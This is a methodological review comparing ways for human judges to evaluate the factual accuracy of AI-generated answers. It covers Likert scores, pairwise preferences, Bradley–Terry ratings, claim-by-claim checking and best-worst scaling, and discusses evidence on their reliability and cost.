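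The mean score and the preference ratio can both pick the wrong system over a wide range of cases. Suppose X always gets the middle score, while Y gets the top score in a share p of cases and the bottom score in the rest. If a top score is worth 1, a bottom score 0 and a middle score v, Y is worth more than X only when p is greater than v. But Y wins on both measures whenever p is greater than one half. When v is 0.9, both wrongly pick Y for every p between 0.5 and 0.9. If v is 0.1, because even a small slip makes an answer nearly useless, both wrongly pick X for every p between 0.1 and 0.5.

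Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested averages on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. They expected five results, such as larger models beating smaller ones. Averages of five-point scores produced two of the five, and put human stories significantly below those of the largest model. When judges read samples from two systems and estimated how likely they were to prefer one system's output, all five expected results appeared. The two methods differ in several ways, so unequal steps between scores may not be the cause of the difference in results. Stories also don't contain factual errors that a judge can look up.

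### Better ways to use scores

One remedy is to describe what each point on the scale means. Zouhar and colleagues' scale runs in steps of 5%, and its guidelines describe five bands. A translation in the top band, from 85% to 100%, needs little or no proofreading, while one at 20% or below needs complete retranslation. The older guidelines had four short labels and an instruction to give better translations higher scores.

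In a small test with one translation on the screen at a time, the new version reduced the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation from 15.9 points to 13.4. A sample of the data reproduced the full ranking about as well as before (0.962, compared with 0.964). The new version also had clearer instructions, a longer tutorial and color coding, so the descriptions may not account for all of the reduction in the gap.

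Describing each point on a Likert scale doesn't make the steps between points equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a slider from 0 to 100 instead, which avoids the loss of detail from rounding but doesn't guarantee equal steps either. If the points have clear meanings, though, a researcher can decide what value to give each one. For example, if a researcher evaluating a system that answers medical questions counts a harmless error as 0.9, the paper should report that value so that readers can disagree with it.

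Researchers can also report how many answers received each score, which requires no extra ratings. If a table showed that system Y got the lowest score 40% of the time, readers would see a problem that is hidden in its mean of 2.2. Su and colleagues' mean of 2.41 for the correctness of RBG's answers has the same weakness. It could come from either of two systems that most people would feel very differently about using: one that got a 2 on 59% of its ratings and a 3 on the rest, or one that got a 1 on nearly 30% and a 3 on the rest.

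Researchers can sometimes tell which system is better from the full distribution, without assuming anything about the size of the steps between scores. They compare the share of each system's answers that scored at least 2 and the share that scored 3. A system that is ahead on both is better for anyone who values higher scores more. System X's shares are 100% and 0%, and system Y's are 60% and 60%. Neither is ahead on both, so the choice depends on how much each score is worth.

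Statisticians also have ordinal models, which are made for ordered scores. These models assume that a judge perceives quality on a continuous scale and gives a 1 below one cutoff, a 3 above a higher cutoff and a 2 in between. The cutoffs are estimated from the data, so they need not be evenly spaced, and they can differ between judges, since some are harsher than others. The researcher then compares the systems on the underlying scale.

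A standard ordinal model assumes that each system's quality varies by the same amount from answer to answer, which is false of X and Y. It can estimate where judges draw the line between a 1 and a 2, but not how much a wrong answer matters to the reader.

### Putting comparisons on a common scale

Supporters of comparisons have a reply to the complaint about opponents. If enough systems have faced each other, researchers can use the Bradley–Terry model to put them all on one scale. The model gives each system a strength, s, and assumes that the chance of system i beating system j is:

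P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose judges last year preferred system B to an older system in 75% of comparisons. If the older system's strength is 1, B's is 3, since 3/(3 + 1) is 75%. This year a new system beats B in two thirds of comparisons, so its strength is 6. The model predicts the new system would beat the older one in 6/7 of comparisons, or 86%, although no judge has compared them. With many systems and noisier results, a computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

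Chatbot Arena's ratings work in much the same way, but on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. The ratings allow comparisons between systems that have never been compared directly, and they can account for the strength of each system's opponents.

The model depends on the results being roughly consistent with a single ranking. Systems E, F and G, which beat each other in a circle, would all get the same strength. They are equally accurate, so this is correct, but the model would also predict that each pair splits its comparisons evenly, when in fact one system in each pair wins two thirds of them.

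The model also does not recover the size of a difference in accuracy. If a system that makes one error per answer always beats a system that makes two, the model would give it an infinite lead in strength, because no finite lead predicts a perfect record. A system that makes ten errors would get the same infinite lead if it always beat one that makes eleven.

The strengths still describe only how systems compare with each other, not how accurate each one is, because doubling every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. A researcher can partly solve this by including answers whose errors experts have already counted, so that readers know what one point on the scale stands for. Liu and colleagues included human-written answers in their rankings but report truthfulness ratings only for the four systems, so WebGLM's 43% win rate compares it with people whose accuracy we don't know.

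## The case for checking claims one at a time

With both preference ratios and Likert scores, a judge reads a whole answer and gives one verdict on it. Supporters of claim-level checking object to this because truth is a property of individual statements, and a two-paragraph answer may contain thirty of them, some true and some false. They think judges should say only whether each statement is true, and the score or preference should be calculated from those judgments.

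Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version of this method in *FActScore*. They had three systems of the time write short biographies, then checked the biographies against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones. A judge can't call such a sentence true or false without ignoring part of it.

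### From an answer to a score

Suppose a system writes: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and in Chemistry in 1912." A team that checks claims would go through five steps.

1. *Split the answer.* The two sentences contain three claims: one about her birthplace and one about each prize.
2. *Make each claim stand alone.* The last claim becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", so that a judge can check it without the rest of the answer.
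3. *Find evidence.* The judge searches the web, or a source that the researchers chose in advance.
4. *Label each claim.* The first two are true. The third is false, because she won in 1911. If the judge finds no evidence either way, the claim is "unsupported", which researchers often merge with "false".
5. *Aggregate.* Two of the three claims are true, so the answer scores 67%.

In the last step, a formula sets how much the wrong year matters, and readers can inspect it:

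share of true claims = true claims / all claims

The formula still involves choices, such as whether to count irrelevant claims. Min and colleagues labeled these claims separately, and their figures show that they kept them in the denominator. Perplexity AI, which often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies, scored 71.5%. It would have scored about 85% with the irrelevant claims excluded.

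### Twenty claims or five

Two invented answers show what the counts add:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 5 |
| False claims | 2 | 1 |
| Share of true claims | 90% | 80% |

A judge could reasonably call either answer "more factual", because B has fewer errors but A has a higher share of true claims. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about all 25 claims, but Ana counts errors and Ben compares the share of true claims. Ana will prefer B and Ben will prefer A. Their disagreement would look like noise in a table of preferences, but recruiting more judges would not remove it.

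A researcher who has counts of true and false claims can choose a rule for comparing answers in advance, apply it to each question and report a preference ratio. Su and colleagues told their judges to reward answers with significantly fewer errors, which tends to favor B. Counting errors favors systems that say little, while scoring by the share of true claims favors systems that pad their answers. Adding ten obviously true statements to B would raise its share of true claims from 80% to 93% without removing its error.

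A system's score also depends on how the researcher combines the results. If one system wrote both answers, averaging the two percentages, as Min and colleagues do, would give it 85%, while pooling the 25 claims would give it 88%.

### What changes when judges read smaller pieces

Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, compared two ways of judging the same 120 long summaries. In one, judges rated the whole summary. In the other, they marked each clause as supported or not by the original document, and the score was the percentage supported. Three people judged each summary each way. The researchers put all the scores on a 100-point scale and measured the spread between judges, as a standard deviation:

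| What the summaries described | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with limits on copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Some of this improvement comes from the rating scale. Judges rated whole biomedical summaries on a five-point scale, where a difference of one step is at least 20 points out of 100. If a summary has 20 clauses, judges who disagree about one of them differ by only 5 points. The scale doesn't explain the result for stories, where judges rated whole summaries from 1 to 100. But the researchers took those ratings from an earlier study and hired new people to judge the clauses.

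Disagreements can also cancel out in the overall score. If one judge rejects the third and seventh of 20 clauses and another rejects the fifth and twelfth, both give the summary 90%. A small spread in scores therefore doesn't show that judges agree about which clauses are wrong.

Better evidence for clause-level judgments is that they allowed a more precise comparison between human scores and automatic measures. For biomedical summaries, the uncertainty in the correlation between the two averaged 0.15 with clause-level judgments and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Bunched scores alone would not have produced this gain, because a correlation ignores the scale. But both methods ranked the systems in the same order, so a team that only wanted to find the best system could have used either.

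Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for medical correctness in *CQA-Eval*. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, a third of them written by other physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians judged each answer as a whole and also judged up to six of its sentences. Agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences. But agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 for whole answers to about 0.3 for sentences, perhaps because a sentence's usefulness depends on the sentences around it.

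These figures are Randolph's kappa, which assumes that judges guessing at random would use every label equally often. It is high whenever nearly all the verdicts are the same, and the physicians found nearly all the sentences correct. The 0.9 therefore partly reflects how little there was to disagree about.

When judges rated whole answers for correctness, physicians scored 0.78 out of 1 and GPT-4 scored 0.92. When judges rated individual sentences, the scores were 0.99 and 0.98. The physicians had written shorter answers, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that judges confused length with accuracy. Judges may instead have marked the short answers down for what they left out. Either way, the whole-answer score measured something besides whether the statements were true.

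An older study of chatbots tested yes-or-no labels against both Likert scores and comparisons. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, collected 400 conversations with four chatbots. In their method, ABC-Eval, a judge goes through the chatbot's turns and marks specific behaviors, such as getting a fact wrong. With four chatbots there are six possible pairs, and the researchers counted how many pairs each measure could tell apart at the 5% significance level:

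| Measure | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|
| Factual errors, yes or no for each turn | 6 |
| Informativeness, Likert score for each turn | 4 |
| Informativeness, Likert score for the whole conversation | 2 |
| Informativeness, direct comparison of conversations | 1 |

The contrast is less clear than it looks because none of the Likert scores or comparisons asked about factual accuracy. The nearest equivalent was informativeness, and the chatbots may have differed more in their errors than in how informative they were. Judging every turn also produces about 15 judgments per conversation instead of one. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two measures that used every turn, where the lead is six pairs to four.

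### Whether the verdicts are right

Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience to label claims about 183 people. Two people labeled the same claims for a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system generated the text. Given how often each label occurred, this corresponds to a kappa of very roughly 0.7 to 0.9, which is high for this field. But the choice of material may have made agreement easier, since the researchers chose biographies because they contain specific, checkable facts, and Wikipedia because it is fairly consistent.

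Mistakes by the judges accounted for 21% of their disagreements. Most of the rest involved claims that people could read in different ways, infer from the source without finding them stated, or consider subjective. For example, one claim called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article did too, but someone else had invented the metal detector he was known for.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, used these labels to test SAFE, an automatic version of the method. SAFE uses a language model to extract claims, clear up vague references and drop irrelevant claims. It then searches Google and judges each claim from the results. It agreed with the human label on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers rechecked 100 of the disagreements themselves and found SAFE right in 76 and the human label right in 19.

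The people weren't necessarily careless, because they had checked claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. Min and colleagues had already found that the web supported 3 of 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not. Some of the human "errors" were probably correct answers about whether Wikipedia supported a claim, rather than whether the claim was true.

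Human judges are less accurate on harder claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-generated research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, and 120 of these contained a planted error. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, while someone who rejected every one would have scored 84%. The other 23 hidden claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were on claims with planted errors.

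The specialists did much better as reviewers. Over three further rounds, AI agents proposed verdicts with evidence, the specialists decided whether to accept them, and the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9%. On the resulting benchmark, SAFE judged only 55.9% of the claims correctly and recognized only 40.6% of the supported ones, since the evidence was often spread across a document rather than contained in a search snippet.

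In *LongEval*, Krishna and colleagues found that judges were right 93% of the time about story summaries, half of which contained a planted error. Those judges had all the evidence in front of them. Splitting an answer into single claims makes each question precise, but a judge who checks whether a claim is true, rather than whether a given source supports it, still has to find the evidence. Confident wording can also still make errors harder to notice.

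Verdicts also depend on the rule for doubtful cases. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had specialists with fact-checking experience label claims from AI answers about politics. They marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and true otherwise, even if it was ambiguous or open to legitimate disagreement. Min and colleagues' judges marked a claim unsupported if Wikipedia contained no evidence for it. The same answer could therefore score higher under the first rule than under the second.

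### Cost

Checking claims one at a time takes longer than judging a whole answer. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians spent about four minutes on a whole answer and nearly eight on its individual sentences. In the chatbot study, a conversation took 15.2 minutes with the recommended behavior labels, 4.4 with comparisons and 2.8 with Likert scores for the whole conversation. Min and colleagues paid $4 to have each biography checked in 2023. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert hours to check 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim.

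But part of the saving from whole-answer judgments may come from checking less, since most of the work is in looking claims up.

Researchers can reduce the work by checking a random sample of claims. In *LongEval*, scores from half the clauses correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 with scores from all of them, although the spread between judges rose by 30% to 40%. Bologna and colleagues found that checking three sentences per answer gave similar results to checking six, and took about as long as judging the answer as a whole.

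Sampling claims works better for evaluating systems than single answers. If a judge checks 10 of answer A's 20 claims, the judge has a 24% chance of missing both of its errors. These misses average out over hundreds of answers, but that doesn't help a patient who relies on one answer.

### What counts as a claim

The answer about Marie Curie scored 67% because the team split it into three claims. The same answer would score 50% if each sentence counted as one claim. If the team separated each prize from its year, there would be five claims, four of them true, and the answer would score 80%.

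People do disagree about where to split text into claims. When Min and colleagues had people revise claims drafted by a language model, the revisers split the claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), two doctors reviewed 46 claims that a model had drawn from 20 sentences, and agreed 70% to 96% of the time on various measures of how well the model had split the sentences. Letting judges choose the claims creates a further mismatch, which *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports between experts and a model judge working on the same reports.

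One remedy is a written standard for claims. Wilde and colleagues keep a claim only if it stands alone, is specific enough to check, makes a single assertion and stays faithful to the answer. Another remedy is to judge whole sentences, as Huang and colleagues do, and fail a sentence if any part of it fails. This is simpler, but it treats a sentence with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented.

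*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports the criticism that SAFE's relevance check discards many verifiable claims. Bologna and colleagues warn that judges who rate sentences separately may miss errors that span more than one sentence, such as mistakes about dosages.

For our team, the exact rule for splitting answers into claims matters less than using the same rule for both systems. The people who split the answers should not know which system wrote them.

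### Trivial and dangerous errors

Scoring a text by its share of true claims gives a wrong middle name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a system that is asked how many planets the solar system has. The system could answer "nine", surround this with accurate details, and still get a high score, because the one claim the user wanted is a small part of a long answer.

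One test used a language model to falsify the most important piece of information in the answers to 6,733 questions. The automatic version of FActScore lowered its scores by only about 5% to 7%. A person giving a Likert score might well have noticed that the answers were useless.

Wanner and colleagues respond by labeling each claim as vital, okay or less important. They report the share of vital claims that are true, and flag any answer in which a vital claim is wrong. *MAD-Fact* (2025) instead gives a claim more weight the more often it appears in reference answers from several strong models. This is easy to automate, but a claim's frequency is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be to get it wrong. A warning about a rare drug interaction might be the most important claim in an answer even if it appears in only one reference answer.

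Weighting claims brings back some of the judgment that claim-level checking was supposed to remove. But researchers can publish the weights, and a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the score from the same verdicts. A Likert score doesn't allow this because each judge's weights are unstated.

### What the answer leaves out

A system can make 100% of its claims true by writing one safe sentence. In 2023 ChatGPT declined to write 14% of the biographies that Min and colleagues requested, and these refusals did not count against it. Min and colleagues also give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession.

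Wei and colleagues' answer was a measure called F1@K, which combines the share of true claims (P) with a measure of how much the answer covers (R). *FactCorrector* (2026) defines R as the number of true claims divided by a target, K, with a maximum of 1:

R = min(true claims / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

With a target of 10 true claims, answer A scores 0.95 and answer B scores 0.53. With a target of 4, B rises to 0.89 and A stays the same. The target, K, determines how much the score penalizes a short answer. The choice of K made a large difference in the 2024 results that *HalluLens* (2025) summarizes. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest share of true claims, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

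F1@K rewards any true claim, including trivia. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures how many facts from a reference list an answer includes, and gives more weight to the important ones. This requires someone to decide what a good answer should contain, and people find that hard to judge without a list. When Bologna and colleagues asked their physicians whether answers communicated the relevant risks, agreement was between 0.24 and 0.43, whether they judged whole answers or sentences. The researchers suggest trying checklists of risks, which would let judges mark each missing warning just as they mark a false claim.

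## Whether comparisons are less noisy than scores

Checking claims one at a time is expensive, so many researchers will keep asking judges for a single verdict on each answer. Noise here means the part of that verdict that would change if someone else gave it, or if the same person gave it on another day. Su and colleagues recommend preferences because people use rating scales inconsistently, but they did not measure whether people are more consistent when choosing between answers than when scoring them.

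In the most relevant test, Tang and colleagues asked crowdworkers how factually consistent news summaries were with the original articles. Consistency with an article doesn't guarantee that a summary is true, but it is much closer to factual accuracy than anything else measured in this literature.

### Two collections of news summaries

Tang and colleagues took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, where summaries are typically three sentences long, and 100 from XSum, where they are one sentence long. Four systems of the time (BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM) summarized every article. The researchers grouped the articles into blocks of five, and three workers judged all 20 summaries in each block.

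In one version of the task, workers scored each summary from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In another, called best-worst scaling, they had to pick the most and the least consistent of an article's four summaries, even if all four seemed equally good. The researchers also tried a ten-point scale and a form of best-worst scaling in which workers rated how far apart the best and worst summaries were.

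| Method | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Scores from 1 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst scaling | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Best-worst scaling with strength | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

Best-worst scaling had nearly twice the split-half reliability of five-point scores on CNN/DailyMail, but the scores were slightly more reliable on XSum. Alpha was low with both methods on both datasets, so workers often disagreed about individual summaries.

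### Why the gap between the systems decides the result

The four systems' average scores were much closer together on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, BART averaged 4.02 out of 5, and the other three averaged between 3.86 and 3.89. On XSum, three systems averaged between 3.29 and 3.43, and BERTSUM was well behind at 2.79. When systems are nearly equal, a little noise can change their order from one half of the judgments to the other.

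A simple formula shows how much this matters:

split-half reliability ≈ V / (V + N/n)

V is the variance between the systems' averages, N is the variance of individual scores within a system, and n is the number of scores per system in each half, here 150. On CNN/DailyMail, V was 0.0055 and N was 1.03, which gives a reliability of 0.45. On XSum, V was 0.084 and N was 1.84, which gives 0.87. The published figures are 0.46 and 0.93. The calculation is rough, because it takes the observed averages at face value and treats all the scores as independent. But it suggests that XSum's higher reliability comes mostly from the larger differences between its systems, since individual scores were more scattered there than on CNN/DailyMail.

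The same formula gives 0.88 and 0.93 for best-worst scaling, close to the published 0.88 and 0.90. On CNN/DailyMail, BART's lead over the next system grew from 0.13 standard deviations with five-point scores to 0.34 with best-worst scaling.

Tang and colleagues think this happened because most CNN/DailyMail summaries got a 4 or a 5. In their view, ranking made workers choose between summaries they would have given the same score, which revealed differences that the scores didn't show. Another possible explanation is that workers who saw no factual difference picked the summary that read better. If many workers did this, the ranking would be more reliable but would measure readability instead of factual accuracy. The researchers didn't count the errors in the summaries separately, so they can't rule this out.

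With only four systems, one outlier can also produce a high correlation. The outlier was BART on CNN/DailyMail and BERTSUM on XSum. The order of the other systems was less stable. For example, PEGASUS came second on CNN/DailyMail with five-point scores and third with ten-point scores. BART had the highest average on both collections with five-point scores, ten-point scores and basic best-worst scaling, so a team that only wanted to pick the top system would have chosen BART with any of these three methods.

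The ten-point scale improved all four figures, but on CNN/DailyMail it narrowed the gap in split-half reliability only a little. It also did not make workers use the scale more similarly. The average overlap between two workers' score ranges fell by 0.06 on both collections, to 0.61 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.82 on XSum. The material may again explain the greater overlap on XSum, since workers who see both good and bad summaries have a reason to use more of the scale.

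Tang and colleagues also report that workers gave differing verdicts on 88% of CNN/DailyMail summaries with five-point scores and 75% with best-worst scaling. The best-worst figure is lower partly because that method has only three outcomes (best, worst and neither). Three workers choosing at random with best-worst scaling would differ on about 84% of summaries.

Workers were also inconsistent with themselves. A week after the original task, 43 of them repeated 860 judgments without advance notice. Their scores on the five-point scale changed by 0.92 points on average, although the highest and lowest system averages on CNN/DailyMail were only 0.16 points apart. The paper gives no such figure for best-worst scaling, so it is unclear whether workers' choices would have been steadier.

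### Evidence from judgments that are not about facts

Four other studies compared the methods on qualities other than factual accuracy. Steen and Markert asked about coherence and repetition in summaries. *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) covered the clarity and fluency of three kinds of computer-generated text. Kiritchenko and Mohammad studied how positive or negative people find words and phrases. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists judged the artistic quality of 150 Chinese paintings.

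Some of these researchers report Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the judges rank the items identically and 0 when their rankings show no overall agreement.

| What people judged | Measure | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | Split-half | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Repetition in summaries | Split-half | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of words and phrases | Split-half | 0.95 | 0.98 |
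| Clarity of references to people | Kendall's W | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Fluency of references to people | Kendall's W | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Clarity of weather forecasts | Kendall's W | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Fluency of weather forecasts | Kendall's W | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Clarity of picture descriptions | Kendall's W | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Fluency of picture descriptions | Kendall's W | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Quality of paintings | Kendall's W | 0.70 | 0.80 |

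Comparisons did better in seven of the ten rows. One exception was repetition in Steen and Markert's study, where most judgments gave the top score, meaning the summary had no repetition. Judges who ranked the summaries could not record a tie, so they had to put equally good summaries in order, and some told the researchers this was difficult. Alpha fell from 0.27 with scores to 0.18 with rankings. For coherence, where the summaries differed more, it rose from 0.22 to 0.43.

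This seems to conflict with the CNN/DailyMail result, where scores also bunched near the top but forcing a choice helped. The difference may be that two summaries can both deserve a 5 for consistency without being equally faithful, whereas two summaries without any repetition are equal. For factual accuracy, a forced choice can show which answer is more accurate when both contain several errors, but it is arbitrary when neither contains any, which will happen more often as systems improve. Researchers who use comparisons for factual accuracy should therefore allow ties.

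Belz and Kow found that comparisons helped more with clarity than with fluency. They suggest that judges may find clarity harder to score. Correctness could be similar, since Su and colleagues' judges agreed less about correctness than about fluency, but none of these studies tested that.

Their judges also made 2.5 times as many comparisons as ratings for the weather forecasts, and 3.5 times as many for the picture descriptions. This makes it hard to interpret the extra significant differences found with comparisons. For the clarity of picture descriptions, for example, comparisons found significant differences between 19 of 28 pairs of systems, and ratings between 7. Only the experiment on references to people had equal numbers, with 300 of each. There, comparisons found significant differences between more pairs of systems on clarity (26 against 19, out of 45) but fewer on fluency (24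 against 27). But judges in that experiment compared each system only with a human-written text.

### How much reading a comparison takes

Kiritchenko and Mohammad did use equal numbers of annotations. Best-worst scaling reached a split-half reliability of 0.95 with 30% of the annotations that ratings needed, but each best-worst annotation covered four terms, so people read about 1.2 times as many terms as they did with ratings. The extra reading would matter a great deal for answers whose facts somebody has to look up, though it hardly matters for single words, which take a moment to read.

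Reliability differed most on 83 positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where it was 0.17 with ratings and 0.79 with best-worst scaling. The phrases were probably harder to judge than single words. They were also closer together in sentiment, since all were positive, and this reduces a correlation, as it did for the CNN/DailyMail systems.

The specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study judged the same paintings both ways, so differences between people or materials can't explain the results. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects. Although they had first studied reference paintings for the levels of the scale, they used it very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and one specialist gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases while another did so in 81%.

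Comparisons had a similar problem, because specialists differed in how readily they declared a tie. Some never did, while one did in 26% of cases. Overall, though, they agreed more when comparing directly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, against 0.31 for preferences derived from their scores for the same pairs. This is the cleanest evidence in these studies that choosing can be less noisy than scoring, but the difference is modest. The specialists also made the comparisons after scoring, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped.

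The comparisons took about 108 hours in total, and the ratings took 7. The ranking from one specialist's comparisons correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five specialists in that category. With ratings, one specialist reached 0.79 and a group of three reached 0.91. Each method was measured against its own full ranking, so these correlations are not strictly comparable. But the combined time for three specialists to finish their ratings was about a fifth of what one needed for the comparisons.

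### What subtraction removes

Harsh and generous judges do little damage when everyone scores both systems, as Ana and Ben's scores showed. To see why, suppose that a score has three parts:

score = quality of the answer + judge's offset + noise

The offset is how far above or below other judges this person tends to score. If one judge scores both answers to a question, subtracting the scores gives:

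score for B − score for A = (quality of B − quality of A) + (noise in B's score − noise in A's score)

The offset has gone because it was in both scores.

Subtracting a judge's score for one system from the same judge's score for the other also preserves the size of the difference, which a preference doesn't record. Harsh judges are therefore a reason to have each judge score both systems, but not to replace scores with preferences.

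In Belz and Kow's study of picture descriptions, judges rated each description by moving a slider with no numbers on it. Their offsets were so large that the choice of judge affected the scores more than the choice of system did. Yet judges agreed on how the systems ranked for fluency about as much when they gave ratings as when they made comparisons (0.68 and 0.65).

Subtraction doesn't correct for judges who spread their scores more widely than others. Using preferences keeps this from affecting which text wins. Dividing each judge's scores by their spread also corrects for the difference between judges, and it preserves more information about how much better one text is than another.

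Neither subtraction nor direct comparison helps if a judge consistently prefers one system. Someone who distrusts a chatty style will consistently give the chatty system lower scores and vote against it in comparisons. Steen and Markert simulated evaluations in which the systems were equally good on average but judges had different preferences. When the same three judges read summaries of all 100 documents, standard significance tests found a difference in about 40% of simulations, when they should have done so in 5%. With 60 judges, the error rate was only about three percentage points too high.

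The solution is to use more judges and a statistical model that accounts for differences in their tastes. Steen and Markert also found that a fixed budget is better spent on one judgment for each of many summaries than on several judgments for each of a few. This finding applies to conclusions about systems. A team checking whether a particular answer is correct still needs several opinions on it.

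If Tang and colleagues' workers changed their scores by 0.92 points on average after a week, and the noise was roughly normal, the noise in a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. For the difference between two scores, the standard deviation was about 1.15. BART led PEGASUS by 0.13 points on CNN/DailyMail. Counting only this noise, a researcher would need about 830 pairs of scores for a 90% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% significance level.

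### When a choice beats a subtraction

Now suppose the researcher keeps only the sign of each difference, which turns the scores into derived preferences. Call the true gap between the systems d, the noise in a score difference s, and the number of pairs n. If the noise is normal and the gap is small, the chance that the better system wins a comparison is about:

1/2 + 0.4 × d/s

The share of wins has a standard error of 1/(2√n). Dividing the expected lead over 50% by this standard error shows how clearly the preferences reveal the gap, and the same can be done for the average difference:

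- average difference: (d/s) × √n
- share of wins: 0.8 × (d/s) × √n

The preferences give a signal only about 0.8 times (√(2/π)) as strong as the scores do. The signal grows with the square root of the number of pairs, so a researcher using preferences needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many pairs to match the scores. For BART and PEGASUS, that means about 1,300 pairs instead of 830.

A direct comparison records only which answer won, so it loses the size of the difference. But the judge doesn't have to produce two separate scores, and may perceive the difference more accurately with both answers in view. Direct comparison is therefore better than subtracting one score from the other when its noise is less than about 0.8 times the noise in the score difference.

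This condition is not demanding. If derived preferences pick the better answer 60% of the time, direct comparisons need to pick it about 62.5% of the time. The threshold assumes that comparing two answers takes as long as scoring both. If comparing took half as long, the researcher could collect twice as many comparisons, and comparisons would still be the better choice with up to 1.13 times the noise.

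The penalty of 1.57 also depends on the noise being normal. Preferences do better when a few judges give extreme scores, because an extreme score can shift an average a long way but can reverse only one preference. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution, one standard model of such scores, averaging needs about twice as many pairs as counting preferences.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied the more general problem of estimating the quality of many items. They also found that the better method depends on how noisy each method is and how widely the items vary, but not on the number of items or judgments. Their mathematical guarantees are much looser than the 0.8 threshold, which applies to two systems close in quality. Even for items close in quality, comparisons are guaranteed to be better only if their noise is below about a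 ninth of the noise in a single score, and scores are guaranteed to be better only if comparisons are about 70 times as noisy as a single score.

In a later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues left the exact boundary as an open question. Lee and Courtade have since improved some of the bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

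### Circles, piano notes and spelling mistakes

Shah and colleagues also ran seven experiments, each with 100 crowdworkers. They randomly assigned workers either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into derived preferences, counting a tie as half an error. Five of the tasks had correct answers. The figures here come from the 2015 paper, which revised several of the original ones:

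| Task | Wrong when comparing | Wrong when scoring | Implied noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 0.61 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 0.66 |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 0.80 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 0.85 |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 0.88 |

The last column is a rough estimate of the noise in a direct comparison divided by the noise in a score difference. It assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the two items in a pair are equally far apart for every pair in a task. Comparisons had fewer errors in all five tasks, but only the ratios for circles and piano notes are clearly below the 0.8 threshold.

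The other two tasks had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed. Workers disagreed slightly less with comparisons than with scores when judging the relevance of search results (31% against 35%), but slightly more when judging advertising taglines (44% against 42%).

Spelling is the closest of these tasks to judging factual accuracy, because workers had to find errors in paragraphs of text. They did badly with both methods. When Shah and colleagues combined the judgments of five workers at a time, the estimates had almost the same average squared error, 0.350 with scores and 0.358 with comparisons. Comparisons ranked the paragraphs better, with a rank correlation of 0.28, against 0.13 for scores.

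Comparing was also faster. The median worker took 316 seconds on the spelling task when comparing and 525 when scoring, possibly because a worker can stop counting as soon as one paragraph is clearly worse. A judge of factual accuracy could also stop after finding one serious error, but might then never check the claims that would have changed the verdict.

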